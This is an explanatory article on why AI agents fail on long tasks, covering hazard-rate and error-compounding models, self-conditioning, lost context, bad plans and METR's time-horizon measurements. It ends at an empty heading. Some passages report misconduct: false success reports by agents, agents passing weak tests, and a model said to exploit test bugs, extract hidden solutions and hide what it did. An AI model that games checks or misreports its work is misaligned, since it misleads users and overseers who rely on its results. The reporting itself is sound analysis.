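A *k* below 1 isn't evidence that the hazard rate falls within a task, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks also produces a *k* below 1. Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that even a perfectly measured curve of the Weibull or METR type can never rule out that the hazard rate *rises* within each task and that differences between tasks hide the rise.

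Zhao's solution is to look at repeated runs of the same task. Each task has its own hardness *Z*, and one run succeeds with probability exp(−*Z*(*t*/*s*)ᵏ). Two independent runs both succeed with probability exp(−2*Z*(*t*/*s*)ᵏ), the same as the chance that one run succeeds at an equally hard task 2^(1/*k*) times as long. If the hazard rate is constant, two runs of a one-hour task are exactly as risky as one run of a two-hour task. The two runs are riskier if most of the danger lies at the start, since the agent has to survive the opening twice, and safer if it lies towards the end.

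When Zhao applied this to METR's data, no model showed a falling hazard rate. For the five most capable models in the original data set, runs launched at different times suggested a rising rate. The evidence from the newer, larger suite was weaker. Three of the five leading models that allowed the same comparison showed signs of a rising rate, but when Zhao kept only the tasks on which people had been timed, none of ten leading models showed one clearly. Even a *k* above 1 might only mean that tasks become harder for the agent faster than they become longer for a person. To separate these explanations, testers would have to run the same task cut off at several lengths, which METR has not done. Zhao says AI assistants did much of the mathematics, but the central identity can be checked in one line.

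Agents may therefore be no less likely to fail in the third hour of a task than in the first. People's apparent advantage over models is also uncertain. On METR's human curve, people succeeded at about half of tasks lasting an hour and a half and more than 20% of those lasting 12 hours. A constant hazard rate would predict only 0.4% at 12 hours, which is eight half-lives. People may beat that prediction because they notice and fix their own mistakes. But as Ord pointed out, the curve pools people of different ability, and that alone would make it decline more slowly.

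### Errors that can be repaired

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then at Meta, made an early and much-discussed version of the compounding argument, applied to single tokens. A language model writes one token at a time, each based on those before it. On a slide quoted in PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, LeCun supposed that each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of *n* tokens is then correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ, "assuming independence of errors". In posts reproduced on a Japanese wiki page, *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, he granted that training can reduce *e* but denied that it can eliminate the problem.

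Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but questions the assumptions that the error rate is constant, that errors are independent, and that no error can be repaired. If the error rate were 1% per token, an answer would have a 50% chance of being correct after about 70 tokens, or two or three sentences. Models often write correct answers many times that length, so either the error rate is far lower or most errors do no lasting harm. LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview with Lex Fridman. Fridman asked whether a model might correct itself as it goes, which Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, considers a reasonable reply.

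An agent can complete more runs without a mistake when its errors are not independent. Suppose each of two steps goes wrong 10% of the time. If the errors are independent, both steps go right 81% of the time. If the errors always occur together, for example because both come from misreading the same instruction, both steps go right 90% of the time. At the same error rate, more runs are flawless when the errors are concentrated in fewer runs. If one error makes later errors more likely, the share of flawless runs doesn't change, because this only affects runs that already contain an error.

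Such chain reactions matter if an agent can repair its errors, because they make repair harder. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) collects some evidence that they happen. In one earlier experiment, GPT-4's edits to a program eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% after a failed edit. Harder files, on which any edit is more likely to fail, may explain some of that difference. Another team deliberately placed false results in a model's record and found that its later accuracy fell, which is better evidence that earlier errors cause later ones.

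Wang and colleagues use a simple model to show how much agents can gain by repairing their errors. A run starts clean and has a 3% chance of picking up an error at each step. Once it contains an error, it has a 5% chance per step of failing for good. If the agent never repairs errors, only about 10% of runs survive 100 steps, and about half of those contain an error. If it has a 25% chance of repairing the error at each step, about 60% survive, nearly all of them clean.

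The improvement comes from the agent repairing most of its errors before they end the run. If each step after an error has a 25% chance of repairing it and a 5% chance of ending the run, the agent repairs five errors in six. A 3% error rate then does about as much damage as a 0.5% rate would if every error were fatal, which leaves about a 60% chance of completing 100 steps (0.995¹⁰⁰). The chance of success still falls geometrically with task length, as LeCun argued, but how fast it falls depends on the rate of unrepaired errors. This weakens Ord's 2025 inference that a constant hazard rate suggests agents recover poorly, because an agent that repaired five errors in six would also have an almost constant hazard rate, only a lower one.

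For this reason Miranda thinks the useful comparison is between a model working alone and the same model with a verifier, such as a program that checks mathematical proofs. Suppose an agent gets each step right 90% of the time, so its chance of completing 100 steps alone is 0.003%. If a verifier catches every error and the agent may try each step three times, its reliability rises to 99.9% per step and its chance of completing the task to 90%. But if the verifier misses one error in ten, even unlimited attempts give the agent only 98.9% reliability per step and a 33% chance of completing the task. These figures assume that the agent can retry a step, which may not be possible after it buys the wrong plane ticket, and that it doesn't repeat its first mistake.

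Agents often have the information they need to notice an error but don't use it. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents and found that in 72% of them, the record contained information that contradicted the error before the run failed. In 88% of those cases, no agent acted on it. The researchers used a language model to read the records, and because they sampled only failed runs, their study can't show how often agents notice their errors and go on to succeed.

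### Two attempts to measure the decay

The compounding formula predicts a particular shape of decline, which two 2026 studies tried to measure. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) gave ten open-weight models 396 tasks in software, web research and document processing. They grouped the tasks by how long a person would need: up to 5 minutes, 5 to 30 minutes, 30 to 120 minutes, and over two hours. Each model attempted each task three times in each of two harnesses, producing 23,392 completed runs.

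The paper concludes that success rates fall faster than geometrically as tasks get longer. It assumes that a medium task has twice as many steps as a short one and a long task four times as many, so the geometric prediction is a model's short-task success rate squared for medium tasks and raised to the fourth power for long ones. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks, which predicts 33% on long ones, but it succeeded on only 22.2%. Mistral Nemo also did worse than predicted on medium tasks.

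The averages over all ten models don't support the conclusion. In the simpler of the two harnesses, the models succeeded on 76.3% of short tasks, 59.8% of medium ones, 50.5% of long ones and 52.1% of very long ones. Applying the geometric rule to each model and averaging the results gives 62% for medium tasks, 46% for long ones and, if the number of steps doubles again, 29% for very long ones. The models did slightly worse than predicted on medium tasks, but eight of the ten beat their own predictions on long tasks, and all ten did on very long ones.

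The flattening doesn't prove that agents become more reliable as they work either. Each group contains different tasks, and how long a task takes a person is a poor guide to how many steps an agent needs. Khanal and colleagues report that a document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls, while a software task of the same length needs 15 to 25. Accordingly, the average share of a task completed fell from 0.90 to 0.44 between short and very long software tasks, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 for document tasks. Khanal and colleagues attribute the supposed excess of failures to clustered errors, and in an appendix they derive a formula in which clustering makes a flawless run less likely. But the two-step example shows that, at a fixed error rate per step, clustering makes a flawless run more likely.

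Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, used four artificial tasks to control the number of steps directly. In three, a model had to keep track of account balances, follow a changing variable or apply a series of edits to a short text. In the fourth, it used a tool to follow a hidden chain in which each link revealed the next. Mittal tested nine models, most of them small or old by 2026, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, and analysed 10,664 runs. A geometric curve described the decline in performance better than a straight line or a sudden threshold in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task.

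Mittal also reports that average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third, and concludes that the hazard rate rises during a run. But accuracy would fall even if the risk of a first error never changed. A model that gets an account balance wrong at step 5 will probably still have it wrong at step 20, so average accuracy falls as more runs come to contain an error.

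The hidden chain provides better evidence of a rising risk. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded every time with two or four links, 87% of the time with eight, and 13% of the time with sixteen. At a constant hazard rate, it would have succeeded 76% of the time with sixteen. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 67% to zero between eight and sixteen links, where a constant rate predicts 45%. Judging by the scores, each length was probably tried only about 15 times, but drops this large are unlikely to be chance. On this task, some models did well up to a certain length and then failed abruptly, so tests that stopped at eight links would not have predicted the results at sixteen.

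Mittal's projections to real benchmarks are less reliable. They start from an average reliability of 61% per step and give a 42% chance of completing eight steps, but a single agent with that reliability would complete all eight only about 2% of the time (0.61⁸). An average over models of very different reliability could decline as slowly as the projections do.

A longer run has more steps and leaves the model with more text to read, and either could cause the decline. To separate them, Mittal presented the same operations in three ways: one per message with the full history kept, one per message with a shortened history, and all together in a single message. Each doubling of the number of operations multiplied the odds of success by about 0.64 with the full history and by 0.50 with the shortened history, a significantly steeper decline. Putting everything in one message made the models less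 accurate from the start, but the decline was about as steep as with the full history.

Mittal concludes that the decline comes from the number of steps rather than the length of the text, and warns companies against cutting an agent's history to save money. The warning is well supported for tasks like these, where a model that loses an earlier balance can't work out the next one. The broader conclusion needs more evidence, because these tasks had at most 32 short operations, which take up far less of a context window than the hundreds of tool calls in a long software task. Text length therefore had little chance to hurt performance.

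## Why long runs break down and what keeps them going

A geometric curve describes how quickly agents fail as tasks get longer, but not why. Four problems recur in published records of failed runs: the model repeats its mistakes, loses track of where it is in the task, starts from a bad plan, or reports success before the work is done. Engineers have partial remedies for all four, but these take more computing time, lose information or require human attention.

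### Mistakes in the record

Before each step, a model reads a record that includes its own earlier mistakes. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested whether reading those mistakes harms the model's performance. They gave language models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. Five of the seven open-weight models got the first turn right almost every time. But even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

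The researchers then replaced the model's earlier answers with their own, chose what share of these would be wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. One early slip therefore did not make all the later turns wrong, unlike in Mittal's measurements. Even when the history contained no errors, the models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, solely because the text was longer. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning and suggest that it happens because language models learn to write the most likely continuation of a text, which after many wrong sums is another wrong sum.

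Bigger models solved only part of the problem. Models with more than 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfectly accurate at turn 100 when the earlier turns were free of errors, but their accuracy still dropped when there were earlier mistakes.

Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, did much better. With reasoning turned on, Qwen3 models were about as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer in their history was wrong as when every one was right. Reasoning also let models do far more in a single turn. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, Claude Sonnet 4 could add 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120, while large models that answered directly could add no more than six.

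Later experiments suggest that reasoning weakens the effect without removing it. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, gave 11 reasoning models one or two wrong solutions to a problem and asked them to check these before solving it themselves. On hard problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, one wrong solution cut Qwen3-32B's score from 65% to 41%, even though the Qwen3 family had seemed immune in the addition task. On the 2025 problems, GPT-5 dropped from 88% to 82% and Gemini 3 Pro from 94% to 90%, but each lost nothing on at least one other set of problems. These sets contained only 10 to 21 problems, so differences of a few points are weak evidence. In a further test, models generally still did worse even when the prompt told them that the solution was wrong.

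The two results are compatible because a wrong total is easier to ignore than a wrong approach. In the addition task, Qwen3's written reasoning did not refer to its earlier answers. Cheng's prompts made the model examine the wrong solution, and a wrong solution to a hard problem suggests an approach to it. In a number puzzle where Cheng and colleagues could compare the structure of solutions, attempts made after seeing the wrong draft were more similar to it than attempts from scratch were. Long software tasks are more like the mathematics problems than the addition task, since an agent has to read its earlier work to build on it.

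It is harder to tell how often self-conditioning ruins real runs. Sinha and colleagues read other researchers' notes on failed runs from three agent tests and estimated that 20% of failures on GAIA (questions that require research), 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text world) and 33% on WebShop (online shopping) looked like self-conditioning. But an agent that clicks the same dead link ten times might do so even if it couldn't see its earlier clicks, because the click seemed sensible each time.

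Removing an agent's mistakes from its record can make later work less accurate. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) froze 319 runs in which an agent had entered a wrong value in a grid, such as the wrong venue in a weekly plan. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 then took over with different versions of the record, and the researchers scored the next two or three entries that needed attention, usually including the wrong one. When the record was rewritten so that the agent seemed to have entered the right value all along, the models got 44% of these entries right, compared with 50% with the original record. With a note that named the mistake and gave the right value, they got 66% right, compared with 51% with an empty note of the same length.

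Both edited versions showed the right value. One likely explanation for the difference is that the grid still contained the wrong value, and a model reading the rewritten record had no reason to go back and fix it. A harness should either keep a mistake in the record and label it, or correct both the record and the environment. But the researchers knew the right value, and in ordinary use there is often nobody to supply it.

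Recovering from an error may even help an agent recover from later errors of the same type. In *When to Intervene?* (2026), agents that had recovered from one error went on to recover from 76% of later errors of the same type, but only 47.5% of those of a different type. This gap may also arise because some types of error are easier to repair than others.

Reasoning takes time, and users pay for every token the model writes. Asking a model to recheck its work at every turn is even more expensive. When Sinha and colleagues tried this in the addition task, Gemma 3 models improved at first but filled their context windows sooner and then collapsed. The Qwen3 reasoning models barely improved and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while checking. Showing the model only its last few turns worked better and was less expensive, but this suits tasks like a running total, where the model needs only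 the latest figure. In Mittal's tasks, which depended on older figures, a shortened history made the decline steeper.

### Losing track

A model can be good at every operation in a task and still lose track of its progress. In the addition task, models that only had to look up numbers, or only had to add two given numbers, remained almost perfectly accurate over long runs, but accuracy declined when they had to carry a total from turn to turn. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) similarly reports that inserting blocks of text into a run disrupted a model's running counter far more than its handling of the current item.

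*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated online shop that had to put a laundry detergent on its wish list and check its latest cancelled order. It added the detergent, opened the orders page and read the total. Then it concluded that it still had to add a detergent and began searching again. Agents that run simulated businesses also forget orders they have placed.

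A bigger context window would not necessarily have helped, since the agent had added the detergent only a few steps earlier. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, distinguishes between the number of steps a task needs, the amount of text a model can read at once and the system's ability to retain information between sessions. A model with an enormous window may have no record of yesterday's session, and a harness can keep a long task going with a small window by summarising earlier steps. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) cites research on web agents that succeeded on 40–50% of short tasks, but on fewer than 10% when the same tasks came after a long history of interaction. The necessary information was still in the window, but the agents had mostly lost track of the objective and got stuck in loops.

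Error messages help agents stay on course. In *ASIWorld* (2026), a survival simulation, most agents eventually recovered from explicit errors, though often after much trial and error. They were worse at following instructions they had read early on when no error message reminded them. A progress counter kept them going through long loops, but they tended to skip extra steps at the end that had no counter. Agents may also check less as a task goes on. In *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of long data analyses, they took on average 4.3 fewer steps per request late in a task than early on, and relied more on results they had already computed.

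The simplest remedy is to summarize the run so far, as Codex does. This saves computation, but it requires guessing what will matter later. Suppose the Chicago traveller says at the start that she can't fly before nine in the morning. If the summary keeps only the dates and the budget, the agent may book a seven o'clock flight.

Notes in a file are safer because the agent can reread the exact instruction, and a checklist in the file can serve as the kind of counter that helped in *ASIWorld*. But writing and rereading the notes takes extra steps, and an out-of-date note can mislead the agent at every later step.

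Notes also allow a harness to start fresh sessions, which can save a lot of money. In the hundred-step run that added 1,000 tokens per step, the model read 5.45 million tokens in all. If the run were split into ten sessions of ten steps, with a 2,000-token handover note at the start of each session after the first, the model would read about 1.1 million. But it would lose any information from earlier sessions that the note left out.

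Context folding, which Albayaydh and colleagues describe as a newer proposal, applies the same idea within a run. The agent opens a side branch for part of the task and keeps only a short result. The Chicago agent could read forty hotel pages in a branch and return one line naming the cheapest suitable room. If that line doesn't mention that the room is non-refundable, the agent may book it without taking that into account.

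Chen and colleagues conclude that the harness (the software around the model), rather than the model itself, often limits the length of task an agent can complete, because the same model gets further in a better harness. But they also say it is an open question how much credit belongs to each, and Albayaydh and colleagues found in their synthesis of 27 papers that adding software around the model does not always improve reliability. One person sorted the papers for *The Horizon Gap*, largely by keyword rules, so the survey is a better guide to what researchers study than to how strong their evidence is.

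### Bad starts

Many failed runs go wrong long before the failure is visible. In the 95 failed runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues examined, the first error typically came 18% of the way through, and the failure became visible only after a further 67% of the run. In an extreme case they describe from another test, an agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some code was. Instead of looking for Alex, it renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply.

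The HORIZON benchmark of Wang, Bai and colleagues provides a much larger count of causes. They took short tasks that agents could already complete and lengthened them by inserting necessary steps or joining several tasks together. They then ran two models on the longer tasks. The main text lists these as GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, though some captions name older models. Of the 3,132 runs, 1,995 failed.

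A language model then assigned the failures to seven categories:

- planning errors
- misread instructions
- false assumptions
- trouble in the environment, including changes the agent didn't notice
- forgetting something that is still in the context window
- losing information that no longer fits in the window
- building on earlier errors

The researchers compared its labels with a human's on 40 failed runs and found close agreement.

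| Type of task | Runs | Succeeded | Failures due to planning | Next most common cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Websites | 767 | 24% | 75% | Environment, 11% |
| Command line | 2,146 | 40% | 37% | Misread instructions, 26% |
| Databases | 84 | 37% | 79% | False assumptions, 8% |
| Simulated robot arms | 135 | 42% | 95% | All others together, 5% |

Planning errors caused more than half of all failures. The exact share is uncertain, because the figures by type of task add up to 51% and those by model to 57%. The figure for robot tasks is high partly because the agent wrote its whole plan in advance and a program carried it out, so the agent could not misread a result or respond to a surprise.

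Wang, Bai and colleagues argue that better base models alone are unlikely to solve these problems. But information that no longer fit in the context window accounted for 18% of GPT-5-mini's failures and only 2% of Claude's, while Claude failed more often because of trouble in the environment. At least the memory failures therefore seem to depend heavily on the model. Two models from 2025 are also a narrow basis for a claim about what better ones could do.

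Only about one run in the whole data set fell into the category for building on earlier errors. Sinha's estimates were much higher, at 20% to 48%, possibly because the two groups labelled failures differently. HORIZON's rule is to label each failure by its nearest cause. An agent that plans badly and then repeats the same useless click twenty times could count as a planning failure under that rule and as self-conditioning under Sinha's.

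One remedy is to check the plan before the agent acts on it. TravelPlanner tests whether an agent can plan several days of travel under many constraints. According to Albayaydh and colleagues, GPT-4 produced an acceptable plan 0.6% of the time. Stronger reasoning models reached about 10%, and the best combination of a reasoning model with programs that formally check the plan reached about 65%. But someone has to write each constraint in a form that a program can check, which is feasible for a budget or a departure time and much harder for a request like "somewhere quiet".

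A person can review a plan without any formal rules. This takes attention, but reading ten lines at the start may take two minutes, while an error made 18% of the way through a run can spoil the rest.

Going back to a saved state often isn't enough to rescue a failed run. Wang, Wen and colleagues estimate that restoring the agent's own earlier state would have been enough in 35 of their 95 failed runs. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again.

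### False success

An agent's statement that it has finished is weak evidence that the work is right. The frozen states in the grid experiment came from a set of 1,350 earlier runs. The agent reported that it was done in 1,074 of these, but in 393 of those (37%) the grid still contained a wrong value. The agent had received a message confirming the entry, but the message only meant that the system had saved the value.

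A false report also misleads whoever continues the work. In a second experiment, with simulated everyday apps, Pakhomov and colleagues reversed an agent's last change to a database and had GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 take over. The models completed 45% of tasks when the record listed the change as failed and 28% when it listed the change as successful.

Sometimes the harness produces the false report. Wang, Wen and colleagues searched the records of 58 failed runs by one team of agents. In 26, the model provider's content filter stopped the coordinating agent, and the harness then issued a final answer that no agent had written.

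Models find errors more readily in other people's text than in their own. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) reports that models rejected a wrong claim more often when it was presented as outside text than when the same words appeared as their own reasoning. This supports using a separate reviewer, or at least showing a model its own work labeled as outside text. But relabeling did not make final answers more accurate, because models often reached the right answer without mentioning the wrong claim.

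Wang, Wen and colleagues also favour independent reviewers, which they think could have caught the error in most of their 95 runs. They estimated this from reading the records and did not run such reviewers.

Even a good reviewer lets some errors through and sends back some good work. Suppose 37% of finished jobs contain an error, and a reviewer catches 80% of the bad jobs but also rejects 10% of the good ones. Out of 1,000 jobs, it sends back 359, including 63 with no errors. Of the 641 it accepts, 74, or about one in nine, still contain an error. The user pays for 1,000 reviews and up to 359 repairs.

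A test suite costs much less to run, but writing one may take longer than the job itself, and an agent can pass weak tests without doing the work properly. Chen and colleagues cite research showing that weak tests and leaked solutions explain a substantial share of reported successes on SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark in which agents fix bugs in real software.

### A million moves without a mistake

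One way to avoid most of these problems is to make each part of a task so small that the model has almost nothing to remember or plan. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) did this with the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. A stack of *D* discs requires at least 2ᴰ − 1 moves, so 20 discs require at least 1,048,575. Leading models on their own could usually solve the puzzle with five or six discs but failed completely with more.

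The researchers' system, MAKER, repeats four steps for each move:

1. It makes a fresh call to a language model and supplies only what the model needs for the next move. The model never sees the full history, so it can't imitate earlier errors or get lost in a long record.
2. It discards any answer in the wrong format, because a badly formed answer is a sign that the reasoning may also be wrong.
3. It asks again and again until one answer has *k* more votes than any other.
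4. It makes the winning move and passes the new position to the next call.

Suppose each vote is right with probability *p*, and that all the wrong votes go to the same wrong move, which is the worst case. The right move then wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ).

If each vote is 99% accurate, requiring a lead of three votes leaves an error risk of about one in 970,000 per move, which gives only a 34% chance of a perfect run over a million moves. Requiring a lead of four votes cuts the risk to one in 96 million and raises that chance to 99%. Each extra vote in the required lead divides the risk by 99 and adds only about one call per move.

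Solving the puzzle without an error is still expensive. With a lead of four votes, each move needs about four calls, or 4.3 million for the whole puzzle. If the model were right only 90% of the time, a 98% chance of an error-free solution would require a lead of eight votes and about 10 million calls. The researchers found that fairly small models without reasoning were good enough, which keeps down the price of each call.

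The method depends on very small steps. If each call had to supply 500 moves instead of one, at 99% accuracy per move, the whole sequence would be right only 0.7% of the time. Even if every wrong sequence were different, it would take about 760 attempts for the right one to lead by four votes. The model would write almost 190 times as many moves as it would if it voted on each move separately.

For voting to work, the right answer also has to be more common than any single wrong one. If 60% of the votes went to the same wrong move, requiring a four-vote lead would raise the error rate from 60% to 83%. Voting therefore can't correct a mistake that the model makes consistently. In Sinha's addition task, majority voting improved Gemma 3's performance only slightly, perhaps because every vote was based on the same history of errors.

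The method also doesn't transfer easily to ordinary work. MAKER counts votes by checking which answers match exactly, and two good replies to a customer almost never do. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that a language model could judge whether two answers mean the same thing, but that judge would make errors too. They also assume that someone has already decided what counts as a step. This is obvious for the Towers of Hanoi, and they acknowledge that a conventional program could solve the whole puzzle. They chose it to test whether a language model could be made reliable over a million steps, and found that it could.

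### Half a million lines of code

Large software projects don't divide so neatly, but agents have completed some of them. In 2026, about 50 agent workflows supervised by one engineer moved Bun, a toolkit for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. They ported 535,496 lines in 11 days, or about one line every two seconds, day and night. One person couldn't read code carefully at that rate, so the engineer must have relied mostly on automatic checks and the design of the workflows.

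This port, the Towers of Hanoi and the bioinformatics toolkit that Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt for Epoch AI were all unusually well-defined jobs. The puzzle has a known solution, and the two software projects reproduced existing programs, so the new versions could be checked against the originals. The agents did not have to find out what a customer wanted or resolve a disagreement between departments about the requirements.

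Mistakes were easy to find and undo. Tests for the old version of a program can often check the new one too, which also makes such work convenient for training agents. If a change breaks something, the harness can restore the previous version of the file. MAKER goes further by completing the vote on each move before making it. The Chicago agent can't easily find or undo its mistakes.

People also designed the system the agents worked in. Meyerson and colleagues chose the size of the steps, the information in each call and the voting rule. In a software project, someone has to decide how to divide the code, which agents may change which parts, and what checks a change must pass before it counts as finished. A poor decision on any of these could spread the same fault through thousands of files.

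These runs are also successes that somebody chose to publish. Without a count of similar projects that failed, nobody can calculate a success rate from them. The 11 days exclude the years people spent writing the original Bun and its tests. A company with no such program to copy would have to pay someone to write a detailed specification and a test suite before agents could work in the same way.

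## How long a task agents can complete

METR gives models a fixed set of tasks and counts every failure, so its tests produce a success rate, which can't be calculated from published successes such as the Bun port. Its time-horizon chart is now the best-known picture of how fast agents are improving. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes AI companies competing for higher scores on it and Wall Street investors searching it for signs that the boom is speeding up or fading. METR, which then had about 30 staff, relies mainly on donations. It accepts free computing credits from the big AI companies but no payment.

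### From a set of tasks to a horizon

METR starts with tasks that a program can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as looking up a fact, take a person seconds or minutes. Training a classifier (a program that sorts items into categories) takes about 45 minutes, and training a robust image model takes about four hours.

METR then pays skilled people to do the tasks as fast as they can, with the same instructions and generally the same tools as the agents. These people have about five years of relevant experience on average, and about four typically attempt each task. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. One very slow person raises this less than it would raise an ordinary average. If two programmers finish a task in 32 and 128 minutes and a third gives up, only the first two times count, and the task's length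 is 64 minutes (the square root of 32 × 128), compared with an ordinary average of 80.

Next, the model attempts each task several times, within limits on tokens and time. Software and staff check for runs in which the model may have cheated, for example by finding the answer key, and several people review those runs before METR finalizes the score.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the results. This is an S-shaped curve that starts near 100% success for very short tasks and falls towards zero for very long ones:

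ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *a* − *b* log₂ *t*.

Here *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person *t* minutes, and *p*/(1 − *p*) is the odds of success. Each doubling of task length divides the odds by the same factor. The values of *a* and *b* are the ones that best fit the runs. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the odds are even, which is 2^(*a*/*b*) minutes. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the odds are 4 to 1.

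Suppose an agent attempts five tasks 20 times each, with these results:

| Time a skilled person needs | Successes in 20 runs | Odds of success |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 18 | 9 to 1 |
| 16 minutes | 15 | 3 to 1 |
| 64 minutes | 10 | 1 to 1 |
| 4 hours 16 minutes | 5 | 1 to 3 |
| 17 hours 4 minutes | 2 | 1 to 9 |

Each time the task becomes four times as long, the odds of success fall to a third. The 50% horizon is 64 minutes. An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, which fall between the 4-minute and 16-minute tasks, and the formula gives an 80% horizon of 11 minutes. Real results are much more scattered than these, so the curve passes near the points rather than through them.

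To estimate how uncertain a horizon is, METR randomly resamples its tasks and runs many times and refits the curve each time. The 95% confidence interval covers the middle 95% of the resulting horizons. The interval mainly measures how much the horizon might have differed if METR had chosen other tasks of the same kind.

### What the number means

A two-hour horizon measures task difficulty, not running time, and it doesn't mean that every two-hour task has an even chance of success. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that in 83% of cases, a model's repeated runs at a task either all succeeded or all failed. If the chance of success depended only on the task's length and the runs were independent, this would happen about 60% of the time. Success depends a lot on which task the agent gets, as GPT-5's results also showed.

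The people METR times also know little about the project beforehand. METR compares them to a new hire or a freelance contractor, so their times are probably longer than an expert would need in daily work. An employee who has maintained a program for years might take 15 minutes to fix a fault that takes a contractor two hours, because the contractor has to read the code first. An agent with a two-hour horizon may therefore save that employee only 15 minutes.

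An agent's time horizon in software also doesn't carry over to other jobs. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, but from different starting points, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude. An agent that can do four hours of programming might manage only a few minutes of some other office task.

### The measurements

METR has changed its suite of tasks, and horizons from different versions are not directly comparable. It introduced the first version, Time Horizon 1.0 (TH1), in March 2025 and used it for models released up to November of that year. Time Horizon 1.1 (TH1.1), released in January 2026, increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31. METR also replaced the software that runs the tests, though this made little difference to most scores.

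The table gives 50% horizons in both versions as METR published them in January 2026, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model | TH1, minutes | TH1.1, minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 (44–144) | 101 (58–170) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
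| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

GPT-5's horizon grew by 55% between two versions of the task suite, from 2 hours 18 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes, although the model had not changed. METR attributes such shifts mainly to the new mix of tasks and to chance. A one-hour difference between models measured on different versions is therefore very weak evidence of which is better.

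The new suite also made progress look faster, because most older models' horizons fell and the newer ones' rose. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days on TH1 to 131 days on TH1.1, and the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, partly because METR reused the oldest models' TH1 values instead of retesting them.

In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, the part of the curve fitting that prevents extreme shapes. The correction lowered some recent models' horizons by up to 20%, so the January figures for those models are too high.

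By April 2026, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, twice its estimate for GPT-5.2, which had come out two months earlier. But *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, and quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

In May, METR listed an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview with a time horizon of "at least 16 hours". It gave only a lower limit because it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable on TH1.1. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts the model's 80% horizon at about four hours.

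OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was even harder to measure because it cheated more than any public model METR had tested. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, it exploited bugs in the test environment, extracted hidden solutions and tried to hide what it had done. Its 50% horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on whether METR counted such runs as failures, counted them as successes or left them out.

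The higher figure is at least nine times the length of any task in the suite, so it comes from extending the curve far beyond the data. METR did not consider any of the estimates a reliable measure of GPT-5.6 Sol's ability, and it believed the model was not far ahead of other leading ones.

METR doesn't test every important model. In August 2026, for example, its chart still lacked Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. A period without a new record may therefore mean only that METR hadn't finished a test, which takes at least one or two weeks once the runs begin.

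### The November 2026 update

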